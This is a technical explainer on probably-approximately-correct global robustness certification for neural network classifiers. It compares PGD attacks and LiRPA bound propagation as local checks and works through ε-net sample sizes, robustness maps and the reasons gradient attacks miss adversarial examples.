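# Attacks or proofs as the local check in sampled global robustness guarantees: PGD and LiRPA compared

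## What does a local robustness check tell us, and why is it not enough?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier to keep its prediction when the input changes slightly. Neural networks often lack it. A change too small for a person to notice can change the predicted class, which matters when the network steers a car or helps with a medical diagnosis. A local check reports how far one input can move before the predicted class changes, but users also want to know whether the inputs nobody has checked are safe. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw a random sample of inputs, check each one, and infer how rare fragile inputs are. The local check can be either an attack, which searches for a damaging change, or a proof that no such change exists, and the strength of the final guarantee depends on which is used.

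A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and returns one score, called a logit, per class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, giving class c the share exp(f(x)_c) / Σ_j exp(f(x)_j). The share of the predicted class is the prediction confidence, written κ. Because κ is only a fixed function of the logits, it need not equal the probability that the prediction is correct, and a network can return 0.99 for an input it misclassifies.

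To define robustness, we also need a measure of how much an input has changed. The L∞ norm measures the largest change in any coordinate, so the L∞ ball of radius ρ around x contains every input whose coordinates all lie within ρ of those of x. In two dimensions, the ball is a square with side 2ρ. For a grey image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.1 means that every pixel can become lighter or darker by up to 0.1 at the same time. An adversarial example is a point in the ball that the network puts in another class than x. The true radius r* is the distance from x to the nearest point that the network puts in another class, and it does not depend on ρ.

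*SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), takes "another class" to mean any class other than the correct label. Blohm and colleagues take it to mean any class other than the network's own prediction on x, which is practical because the check then needs no labels. Under their definition, an input can be very robust and still be misclassified.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

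Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate their verifier on a network with two inputs and two hidden units, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). ReLU keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Subtracting both units from 1 gives a toy classifier with margin

m = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

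Let the first class have logit m and the second a constant logit of 0, so the network predicts the second class when m is negative. At the centre (0,0), both units are zero, the margin is 1, and the confidence is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

To find the true radius at the centre, split the plane by which units are active:

- Where x1 is at least |x2|, both are active and their sum is 2·x1.
- Where |x2| is greater than |x1|, one is active and the sum is x1 + |x2|.
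- In the wedge that remains, on the left, both are zero and the margin stays at 1.

Inside the ball of radius ρ neither x1 nor |x2| exceeds ρ, so the sum never exceeds 2ρ and the margin never falls below 1 − 2ρ. The point (ρ, 0) reaches that minimum. The margin can therefore turn negative only when ρ exceeds 0.5, and r* = 0.5. (Points at distance exactly 0.5 still have m ≥ 0. The class changes immediately beyond them.)

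Splitting by cases is easy with two ReLUs, which have four on/off patterns between them. A thousand ReLUs have up to 2^1000.

### Attacks and verifiers

An attack tries to find an adversarial example. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, follows the gradient of the network in small steps while staying within the allowed radius. Anybody can verify an example it finds by running the network on that point and seeing the class change, but if it finds none, one may still exist that the attack missed. For example, if an attack on the toy network tries (0.8, 0), where the margin is −0.6, and stops there, it reports a radius of 0.8, although the class already changes just past 0.5. The radius that an attack reports is always an upper bound on r*.

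A verifier tries to prove that the ball contains no adversarial example. For each rival class, Li and colleagues minimise the predicted class's logit minus the rival's over the ball. If every minimum is positive, the input is robust. Computing these minima exactly gives an exact answer, but many verifiers compute only lower bounds on them, which takes much less computation. Linear bound propagation (LiRPA) does this by replacing each nonlinearity with linear bounds. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues work with zonotopes, sets that follow a similar idea. On their example network, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the zonotope puts the sum of the hidden units between 0 and 3, although the true maximum is 2. Such loose bounds make a verifier reject inputs that are robust, so the radius it can certify is a lower bound on r*.

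A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input as robust, and complete if it decides every query given enough time. Complete verification takes a lot of computation because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Li and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would.

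Current tools are nonetheless good at single queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen of them, with α,β-CROWN first. That tool combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits a hard query into easier ones. A typical query consists of one digit image, a classifier, a radius and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unfinished query earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, so the scoring penalizes unsoundness far more than incompleteness. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification becomes difficult in practice for networks with more than a few million neurons.

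### From one input to every input

Even a perfect local robustness check on one image doesn't tell us whether the network is robust at the next. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) gives three reasons why running more local checks does not solve this. The input space has too many dimensions for a finite set of balls to cover it in practice, robust balls imply nothing about the inputs outside them, and each query takes a noticeable amount of time. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, illustrates the first reason. Each image has 784 pixels, and a ball of radius 0.1 spans a fifth of each pixel's range, so covering all possible images takes 5^784 balls, or about 10^548.

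Those balls also could not all pass. If every possible image had a true radius greater than some positive ρ, however small, we could move in a straight line from any image to any other, in steps no longer than ρ, and no step would change the class. The classifier would then give every image the same class. Any useful classifier has decision boundaries, and a small change to an input next to a boundary can change its class. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) also concludes that only a degenerate model can be locally robust at every point.

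A global requirement must therefore exempt some inputs. Leino and colleagues build networks with an extra output that means "no prediction" and require a strip of inputs with that output between any two classes. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) keep the network unchanged and exempt inputs on which its softmax confidence is low. Blohm and colleagues adopt that condition, requiring for every input x that if the prediction confidence is at least κ, then the radius is at least ρ.

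In the toy network, higher confidence guarantees a larger robustness radius. Moving each coordinate by at most ρ changes the margin by at most 2ρ, and a confidence of κ means a margin of size ln(κ/(1 − κ)). An input with confidence 0.9 or more therefore has a margin of size at least 2.2, so its true radius is at least 1.1. At confidence 0.5 the guaranteed radius is zero because the input lies on the decision boundary.

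In a real network, inputs classified with high confidence may still lie close to the decision boundary, so we have to check whether they do. On a small network that classifies credit risk, Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75.

Definitions differ on whether a change of class counts as a violation when the network has low confidence at the perturbed point. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with confidence 0.95 and a slightly altered copy as a cat with confidence 0.6. The 2024 definition counts this as a violation. In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues propose a symmetric version that does not, arguing that an operator who discards predictions below 0.8 would never act on the cat prediction. That seems reasonable where such an operator exists. Blohm and colleagues keep the stricter condition, under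 which any change of class counts.

### How far exact global verification reaches

A local query fixes an input x, whose class is known in advance, and varies only the perturbed point within a small ball. A global query lets both points vary over the whole input space and compares two executions of the network, which is why the literature calls it a 2-safety property. The usual method joins two copies of the network and verifies the pair. This doubles the number of neurons, and the much larger region makes linear bounds looser. Bounding the two copies separately can also overstate the difference between their outputs, a problem local queries do not have. For example, two copies of the toy network's hidden layer give identical outputs for the same input. But Athavale and colleagues calculate that if we bound each copy separately with a zonotope and then subtract, the difference appears to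 range from −1 to 1. They address this by carrying a bound on the difference through the layers alongside the bounds on each copy.

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also track differences and split the query in two whenever the bounds are too loose. The largest networks in four recent studies give an idea of the state of the art.

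| Work | What it establishes | Largest network | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | same class around every confident input | 50 neurons, tabular data | softmax approximation worsens with more classes |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024 | lowest confidence above which the class holds | 2,077 neurons, digit images | some bounds still far apart after three hours |
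| Athavale and colleagues, 2026 | same class around every confident input | 500 ReLUs, 561 inputs | larger radii and lower confidence |
| Fukuda and colleagues, 2026 | limit on the change in one output | 9,518 neurons, digit images | 319 of 817 queries solved |

Blohm and colleagues describe exact methods as limited to networks with hundreds of parameters, a limit that the networks of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen already exceeded. But the last row makes the field look more advanced than it is. Fukuda and colleagues bound how much an output changes, which does not by itself show whether the class changes. For images, their "global" region is a box around a chosen picture in which each pixel can change by at most 12/256. The third row is a stronger result, since it covers the entire input range of a network that recognises human activities from sensor readings. At a radius of 0.001, the proof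 for confidence above 0.6 takes 1.4 seconds. At 0.01, the tool proves the stricter property only at confidence 0.99, and at lower thresholds it reaches its two-hour limit or runs out of memory.

A proof about confident inputs can also be true only because no input is confident enough for it to apply. If the toy network's inputs must lie between −1 and 1, its margin does too, so its confidence never exceeds 0.73 and the guarantee for confidence 0.9 covers no inputs. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this risk. For one of their four benchmarks, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, their quick check found no sufficiently confident input, so it could not rule the risk out.

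Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence as the gap between the two highest logits. For a 550-neuron digit classifier, they looked for the lowest confidence at which a radius of 0.1 is safe. Averaged over pairs of classes, this threshold was between 49% and 59% of the highest confidence the network can produce on any input. The most confident images in the dataset reached about 30%, so going by those averages, the guarantee covers no image in the dataset. The verifier has to cover every array of pixels, including noise that no camera would record, because nobody has a formal description of which arrays are meaningful images.

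A random sample doesn't need such a description, because its inputs come from the distribution the user cares about. Blohm and colleagues therefore bound the probability that a confident input drawn from that distribution is fragile, rather than requiring that no confident input be fragile. They need only a large enough sample and a local check to run on each input in it.

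## How do checks on a sample become a statement about all inputs?

Running the network on an input gives a prediction confidence, and running the local check gives a radius. Blohm and colleagues keep only these two numbers. Each input, whether it started as two numbers or as 784 pixels, becomes a point in a plane, with confidence on the horizontal axis and reported radius on the vertical axis.

For a chosen radius ρ and confidence κ, a counterexample is an input with confidence at least κ and a reported radius below ρ. If we plot inputs with confidence on the horizontal axis and reported radius on the vertical axis, the counterexamples lie in the region R(ρ, κ), below ρ and to the right of κ. We first want to show that a random input falls in this region with probability less than ε.

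The theorem concerns the radius that the check reports, not the true radius r*. It requires only that the sampled inputs be drawn independently from the distribution of interest and that the check apply the same rule to each input, regardless of the others. A broken check that returned 0.5 for every input would meet these conditions. The theorem would then correctly guarantee that reported radii below 0.5 are rare, but the guarantee would be useless because the reported radii would not depend on the true ones.

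### One region chosen in advance

Suppose a user decides before drawing any inputs to test confidence 0.9 and radius 0.05. If the region of counterexamples has probability ε or more, a random input misses it with probability at most 1 − ε, and s independent inputs all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^s, which is less than e^(−εs). To push this below δ, we need

s ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

With δ = 0.01, this requires about 46,050 inputs for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1,840 for ε = 2.5·10⁻³. If none of them is a counterexample, we conclude that the region has probability below ε. This procedure wrongly reaches that conclusion at most 1% of the time.

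The calculation applies only to a region fixed before the sample is drawn. Suri (2019) explains in *Epsilon Nets and VC Dimension* that a region chosen afterwards can be made to avoid every sampled point. If any set of inputs could count as a region, one could always choose the set of all inputs outside the sample, which can have nearly all the probability. One sample can therefore serve for every region only if the regions are too simple to be shaped around the sampled points.

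### Why these regions are simple enough

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of regions is. A family shatters a set of points if, for every subset of them, some region contains exactly that subset. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters.

The regions R(ρ, κ) can shatter two points. Take one input with confidence 0.6 and radius 0.02, and another with confidence 0.9 and radius 0.05:

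- R(0.03, 0.5) contains only the first.
- R(0.06, 0.8) contains only the second.
- R(0.06, 0.5) contains both.
- R(0.06, 0.95) contains neither.

These regions cannot shatter three points. Among any three points, a region that contains both the one with the lowest confidence and the one with the largest radius must also contain the remaining point. The VC dimension d is therefore 2.

An ε-net is a sample that contains at least one point from every region whose probability is ε or more. If a sample is an ε-net and contains no point of R(ρ, κ), that region has probability below ε. This holds for all pairs (ρ, κ) at once, including pairs that the user chooses after looking at the results. Haussler and Welzl showed in the 1980s that a large enough random sample is very likely to be an ε-net if the family of regions has finite VC dimension.

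The proof uses a trick that *Double sampling* (Har-Peled, 2022) explains step by step. The steps below use ε = 10⁻⁴ and s = 989,534.

1. Suppose the sample N fails, so some region of probability at least ε contains none of its points. Imagine drawing a second sample T of the same size. On average at least 99 points of T land in the missed region, and at least 50 do so with probability above 0.99999.
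2. N's failure is therefore almost exactly as likely as a different event: some region contains no point of N but at least 50 points of T.
3. Pool the two samples and shuffle them into two halves. For a given region with at least 50 points in the pool, the chance that all of them end up in T is at most 2^(−50).
4. There are infinitely many regions, but they pick out only a limited number of different subsets of the pool. Sauer's lemma bounds this number by (2s)^d, here about 3.9·10¹².
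5. Multiplying the number of subsets by the chance for each one bounds the probability that N fails, at about 0.0035 in this case. (The general formula below uses εs/2, here about 49.5, instead of the whole number 50, which gives 0.005.)

Har-Peled identifies the second step as the crucial idea. The original failure, which depends on the unknown distribution of all inputs, is replaced by an event that depends only on how a finite pool is split in two.

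### How large the sample must be

Blohm and colleagues keep track of the constants in this proof, which textbook versions usually hide. A random sample is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))).

Because s appears on both sides, they find the smallest solution numerically. The last term accounts for the small chance that T contains too few points from the missed region, and is negligible at these sample sizes.

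The full guarantee also needs a second statistical bound, on how many inputs are confident. Each bound may fail with probability at most δ/2, so the formula uses 0.005 when δ = 0.01. For ε = 10⁻⁴, the sum in brackets is 5.3 + 29.0 and the factor in front is about 28,854, which gives 989,534 inputs. For ε = 2.5·10⁻³, the formula gives 31,635 inputs.

Most of the required sample size comes from the term d ln(2s), which is needed to cover every region. Extra certainty requires relatively few additional samples. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the larger sample only to about 1.27 million.

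The required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. A sample of 989,534 inputs is enough for a network with 39,000 parameters and for one with 9.5 million, although each check takes longer on the larger one.

Measuring more properties would require more inputs. Blohm (2025) proves in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, a thesis on the same method, that regions defined by k thresholds have VC dimension k. With a third measured property and its own threshold, the formula would require about 1.44 million inputs.

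### From rare counterexamples to reliable confident predictions

So far the bound covers a joint event, in which an input is both confident and fragile. That event can be rare just because confident inputs are rare. If only one input in 20,000 reaches confidence 0.9999, the joint probability is below 10⁻⁴ even when every one of those inputs is fragile. Users want to know how often a prediction is fragile *given* that it is confident, which is the joint probability divided by the probability of being confident:

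Pr(radius < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) = Pr(radius < ρ and confidence ≥ κ) / Pr(confidence ≥ κ).

The ε-net bounds the numerator from above. For the denominator, Blohm and colleagues choose a minimum share p_min and look for a confidence level that at least this share of all inputs reaches. They sort the sampled confidences from lowest to highest and take the one at position

i = s(1 − p_min) − √(2s(1 − p_min) ln(2/δ)),

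rounded down. Call this confidence κ_max. (Their lemma describes it as the i-th largest value, but the proof counts from the smallest, as Blohm does in the thesis.) The square root is a safety margin against a sample that happens to contain too many confident inputs. With p_min = 0.01 and the larger sample, i is 976,416, so about 1.3% of the sampled inputs lie at or above κ_max rather than exactly 1%. With p_min = 0.05 and the smaller sample, about 6.8% do.

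Now the two bounds combine. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the following holds for every radius ρ and every confidence κ up to κ_max: if the sample contains no counterexample for (ρ, κ), then

Pr(reported radius < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) < ε/p_min.

Blohm and colleagues use the first setting with PGD, where ε/p_min = 10⁻⁴/0.01, or 1%. They use the second with LiRPA, whose checks take longer, and there the ratio is 2.5·10⁻³/0.05, or 5%. The two guarantees therefore differ in strength, apart from any difference in what each check's radius means.

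The probability 1 − δ refers to the sampling procedure. If many people each drew their own sample, at most 1% of them would get a misleading one. The 1% or 5% refers to new inputs and is an average over all confident ones. Fragile inputs can cluster, so if a class makes up less than 1% of the confident predictions, every prediction of that class could be fragile under the first guarantee. Blohm and colleagues want to add the predicted class as a property in future work.

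The theorem's bound is looser than necessary at lower confidence levels. If we know that half of all inputs have confidence at least κ, the joint bound of 10⁻⁴ gives a conditional bound of 0.02%, far tighter than 1%.

### The robustness map

Because the guarantee covers all pairs of radius and confidence level, we can sample first and then look up the best radius for each confidence level. The robustness map M(κ) is the smallest radius that the check returned among sampled inputs with confidence at least κ. It is therefore the largest radius for which no sampled input is a counterexample at confidence level κ.

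Here is a sample of five inputs, far too small for a real guarantee, sorted by radius:

| Reported radius | Confidence | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | M = 0.01 up to confidence 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | M = 0.02 from there up to 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | none, since 0.80 already covers it |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | M = 0.05 from there up to 0.97 |
| 0.06 | 0.92 | none |

The map is a non-decreasing step function of confidence. In practice, it stops at κ_max. Above κ_max, the bound on the joint event still holds, but too few inputs are that confident to certify the conditional bound.

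To use the map on a new input, we run the network once, read off the confidence κ and look up M(κ), without running the local check. The chance that the check would report a radius below M(κ) is less than |M|ε, where |M| is the number of steps in the map. This bound is needed because the theorem above covers all inputs above a fixed confidence, whereas here each input has its own threshold. The area under the staircase is a union of |M| rectangles, one per step, and each lies in a region of probability below ε, so their total probability is less than |M|ε.

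In Blohm and colleagues' experiments, the maps had between 3 and 60 steps with PGD and between 3 and 15 with LiRPA. At the ε used for each method, the bound is at most 0.6% for PGD and 3.75% for LiRPA. Rounding the radii down merges steps and keeps the guarantee valid, so a user can accept smaller radii to get a tighter bound.

A single bad input can lower a large part of the map. If one of 989,534 inputs has confidence 0.99 and a reported radius of 0.001, M cannot exceed 0.001 at any confidence up to 0.99. This is appropriate for a safety guarantee, but the map describes the worst inputs in the sample, not how typical they are.

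### What it costs to cover every pair

The ε-net needs about 21 times as many inputs as the calculation for one fixed pair when ε = 10⁻⁴, and about 17 times as many when ε = 2.5·10⁻³. Whether the larger sample is worthwhile depends on how much the user can decide in advance.

Fixing κ alone is enough to use the calculation that needs fewer samples. For a given κ, the regions for different radii are nested, so a sample that hits the smallest region of probability ε also hits all the larger ones. Blohm uses this argument in the thesis to bound a single quantity by the most extreme value in a sample. The thesis's printed formula for the sample size lacks a minus sign. A user who needs only one confidence threshold can therefore check 46,050 inputs and take as ρ the smallest radius reported for the inputs that meet the threshold.

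Far fewer checks are needed if only the conditional probability matters. In that case, the procedure draws inputs, discards those with confidence below κ, and runs the local check on the rest. Since 0.99^459 is less than 0.01, 459 confident inputs give the same 1% bound with the same 99% certainty if they all pass. For a 5% bound, 90 are enough. If only 1% of inputs are confident, finding 459 of them takes about 45,900 draws, but each discarded draw requires only one run of the network. Testing ten thresholds, each with a tenth of the allowed failure probability, takes 688 checks per threshold, or fewer than 7,000 in total.

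So the large sample is not worthwhile for someone who only wants a 1% bound at a few thresholds. Its benefits are that it covers all confidence levels, gives much tighter bounds where confident inputs are common, and provides the bound |M|ε for new inputs.

Even for that purpose, 989,534 is more than these regions require. The theorem applies to any family with VC dimension 2 and doesn't use the fact that ours are nested at each confidence level. To use it, we divide the confidence axis into strips of probability ε/10, which makes 100,000 strips for ε = 10⁻⁴. We then take any region of probability at least ε and move its left edge to the next strip boundary. The region loses less than ε/10, so at least 0.9ε remains. Because the regions at each boundary are nested, the sample only has to hit the smallest one with probability at least 0.9ε. This leaves at most 100,000 regions, all fixed before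 sampling, and the chance of missing any of them is at most 100,000 · e^(−0.9εs). Setting this to 0.005 gives about 187,000 inputs, less than a fifth of the theorem's number, for the same guarantee.

| Approach | What the user fixes in advance | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 2.5·10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures at one threshold | κ | 46,050 | 1,840 |
| Strips of confidence | nothing | about 187,000 | about 6,000 |
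| ε-net theorem | nothing | 989,534 | 31,635 |
| Chernoff estimate to within ε | κ and ρ | 1.6 billion | 2.5 million |

The first and last rows use δ = 0.01. The middle rows use 0.005, which leaves the other 0.005 for the bound on confidence.

### Estimating a probability instead of testing for a rare event

An ε-net can only show which regions are rare, so it gives no bound for a pair once the sample contains a counterexample for that pair. The Chernoff bound in the last row of the table limits how far the fraction of counterexamples in a sample is likely to be from the true probability, so it is informative however many counterexamples the sample contains.

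Blohm derives a sample size of (3/ε²) ln(2/δ) for an estimate within ε of the truth. Because ε is squared, a small ε requires a very large sample. The result also covers only one pair of thresholds, and testing a second pair on the same sample adds another chance of error. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality avoids this by bounding the error for all thresholds at once, but the two-variable form that Blohm quotes would still require about 1.3 billion inputs at ε = 10⁻⁴.

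The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chernoff bounds, though, because Blohm's formula covers any true probability up to 1, and large probabilities are the hardest to estimate to within a fixed error. If the true probability is about 10⁻⁴, the same inequality requires only about 159,000 inputs. Estimation is therefore realistic for a user who has one pair in mind and expects a few counterexamples.

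Another option is to summarise the distribution of radii by one of its quantiles. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues define the margin so that a share σ of inputs have a smaller radius. With σ = 0.05, a margin of 0.03 means that 95% of inputs have a true radius of at least 0.03. They argue that practitioners can more easily choose an acceptable failure rate than an acceptable radius, since many industries already set such rates.

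The simpler estimator sorts the measured radii and uses two of them as the ends of an interval for the margin. For example, with 200 radii and σ = 0.05, we expect ten radii below the margin. The actual number follows a binomial distribution, which gives a 95% interval from the 5th smallest radius to the 17th. This works for any distribution of radii. A second estimator assumes that the logarithms of the radii are normally distributed, so it can use the whole sample rather than just the low end.

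Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both estimators on three digit classifiers, drawing repeatedly from radii they had computed in advance. Reliably identifying which of two networks had the larger margin took at least 200 radii with the first estimator and about 100 with the second. Both numbers are far smaller than 31,635, mainly because a 5% quantile is a much easier target than an event with probability 0.25%. The normal assumption would also be riskier for very small σ, where the estimate depends on the shape of a tail in which the sample has few or no points.

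The margin also leaves out prediction confidence. Kielhöfer and colleagues consider every correctly classified input, including those on which the network is unsure, whereas the robustness map gives a separate guarantee at each confidence level and includes misclassified inputs. The two can be compared at the lowest confidence level, where M is the smallest radius in the whole sample. With high probability, less than a fraction ε of inputs have a reported radius smaller than this M, so it is a lower bound on the margin of the reported radii at σ = ε.

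Both methods also depend on how the radii were measured. Kielhöfer and colleagues used a complete verifier and searched a grid of radii in steps of 0.002, so their radii are close to the true ones when the verifier finishes. With PGD or LiRPA, the same statistics would describe the radii those checks produce, not necessarily the true ones.

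## What does a PGD attack establish about one input?

If projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust at that input. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed one.

### How the attack works

The attack changes the input to increase a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of a class. Most evaluations use the correct class, but the check that Blohm and colleagues need uses the predicted class. In the toy network, whose logits are m and 0, the loss at the centre is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which grows as the margin m falls. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each input coordinate increases the loss.

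For a ball of radius ρ around x, one run works like this:

1. Start at x or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each coordinate by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. A coordinate with gradient zero stays where it is.
4. Clip any coordinate that is now more than ρ from its original value, and any pixel outside the valid range. This is the projection.
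5. Run the network on the new point. Stop if the class has changed or the steps have run out, and otherwise return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update rule, with Π for the clipping:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t))).

The rule discards the size of the gradient because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change. Once one pixel has moved by α, moving all the others by α does not increase the distance.

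On the toy network, a PGD run in the ball of radius 0.6 around the centre might start at the random point (0.3, 0.1) and use a step of 0.15. Both hidden units are active there, so the margin is 1 − 2·x1 = 0.4, and its gradient is nonzero only in x1. The first step leads to (0.45, 0.1), where the margin is 0.1, and the second to (0.6, 0.1), where it is −0.2. The negative margin means the class has changed, so the run stops.

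Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They credit Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio with the multi-step version of an older, single-step attack. A single step is often enough against an ordinary network. At radius 0.3, it cut the accuracy of their normally trained MNIST classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%. Networks become harder to attack after adversarial training, in which the training data include the adversarial examples that PGD finds.

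Because one run can get stuck, users usually repeat it from several random starts and keep the worst result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical current set-up of three starts with 20 steps of ρ/4 each. The 20 steps add up to 5ρ, enough to cross the ball two and a half times.

For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points each and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, using more steps and starts still made the attack stronger. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the attack fails to break, fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.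 So at least 3.9% of the images had an adversarial example that the attack with fewer steps and starts missed.

### From an attack to a radius

Standard PGD tests one radius at a time, but the sampling theorem needs a radius for every input. Blohm and colleagues start at the input itself, take many small steps, and report the L∞ distance to the first point where the class changes. They take up to 200 steps of 0.5/256 on MNIST and up to 500 steps of 0.1/256 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

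With steps this small, the check overshoots the boundary only slightly. From the point (0.2, 0) in the toy network, where the true radius is 0.3, a step of 0.002 gives a reported radius of 0.302. Wherever the toy network predicts the first class and the gradient is not zero, the path leads straight to the nearest boundary, so the reported radius is almost exact. In a real network, the gradient at the input may not point toward the nearest boundary. The path then crosses a more distant boundary, and the reported radius can be much too large.

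The step limit also restricts how far the path can go. No coordinate can move more than 200 × 0.5/256, or about 0.39, on MNIST, or 500 × 0.1/256, about 0.195, on CIFAR-10. Blohm and colleagues also cap the distance at 0.5, but no path is long enough to reach it. A path may cover much less than the maximum if the gradient keeps changing sign.

They do not specify what value the check returns when it finds no counterexample. Returning 0.39 would be misleading, since the true radius could be larger or smaller. Recording infinity is better, because the run has put no upper limit on r*. The robustness map should then stop at 0.39 for MNIST and 0.195 for CIFAR-10, because beyond those distances no run could have reached a counterexample and an input passes automatically.

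Blohm and colleagues mention no restarts. Their path passes each distance roughly once, whereas Durgule's set-up searches the same ball three times. A small change would add restarts to a radius check. After each success at distance d, the check would run the attack again in a slightly smaller ball, and it would report the smallest d found. The FAB attack, included in Croce and Hein's (2020) *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, suits this purpose better than PGD because it searches directly for the smallest successful change.

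### A network on which we can calculate the misses

The toy network has a true radius of 0.5 at the centre, so every larger ball contains adversarial examples. PGD finds none of them if it starts at the centre. The input to both hidden units is exactly zero there, and software normally sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD stays at the centre however many steps it runs.

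A random start helps. The ball is a square, and its diagonals divide it into four equal triangles:

- In the right triangle, the gradient moves the point right until x1 = ρ, where the margin is 1 − 2ρ and therefore negative.
- In the upper and lower triangles, it moves the point towards one of the right-hand corners, where the margin is also 1 − 2ρ.
- In the left triangle, both units are off and the margin is flat, so the point stays where it started.

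Given enough steps, a run therefore fails only if it starts in the left triangle, which has probability 1/4. With k random starts, all fail with probability 4^(−k), which is 1.6% for k = 3 and about one in a million for k = 10.

Following the gradient is still far more likely to find an adversarial point than guessing at random. When ρ = 0.51, about 1% of the ball is adversarial, but a run from a random start succeeds 75% of the time.

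The formula 4^(−k) requires knowing which starting points fail. For a real network nobody knows this, and the share that fail may be anything from none to all. We want to know the miss rate μ, the probability that a random input has an adversarial example within ρ but the check reports none. Experiments can give a lower bound on μ by finding examples that an attack missed, but running more attacks can never show that μ is small.

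### Why attacks miss

Flat regions like the left triangle are a simple case of gradient masking, where the network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. New attacks designed around the masking defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

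One of these defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. The encoding is a step function, so it has no useful gradient. Its designers reported 80% accuracy at radius 0.031 when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues left the network unchanged but replaced the step function with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than for adversarial training without the encoding.

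They also list warning signs of masking. Two appear in the toy network when PGD starts at the centre. The attack fails no matter how large the ball is, and random guessing does better, with about 9% of random points adversarial at ρ = 0.6. Another sign is that gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones.

PGD can also fail because of the loss. In a two-class network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − κ, so it shrinks as prediction confidence rises. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient matters only if it rounds to zero. Multiplying the toy network's logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction and true radius the same, but it raises the margin at (0.2, 0) to 600 and shrinks 1 − κ to about 10^(−261). Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD stalls at a point from which it found the boundary before the scaling.

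Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network, where nearly all the gradients were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again. This failure is especially concerning for a guarantee about confident inputs, because they have the smallest cross-entropy gradients. A loss based on the difference between two logits avoids it. Croce and Hein propose one that also divides by another logit difference, so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss.

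PGD can also miss adversarial examples because it takes too few steps or steps of the wrong size. Croce and Hein's version starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows. Across 43 networks, it lowered average robust accuracy under the cross-entropy loss from 54.8% to 54.0%. Replacing that loss with a plain logit difference, while keeping the step size fixed, lowered it to 50.4%, so the loss mattered more than the step size. More steps also helped in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which reports consistently lower robust accuracy with 100 PGD steps than with 20.

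### How much robustness disappears under stronger attacks

Because attacks fail for different reasons, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack. Two are improved versions of PGD with different losses, the third is FAB, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. For an input that resists them all, AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further runs of the network, while Blohm and colleagues' check uses at most 500 gradient steps.

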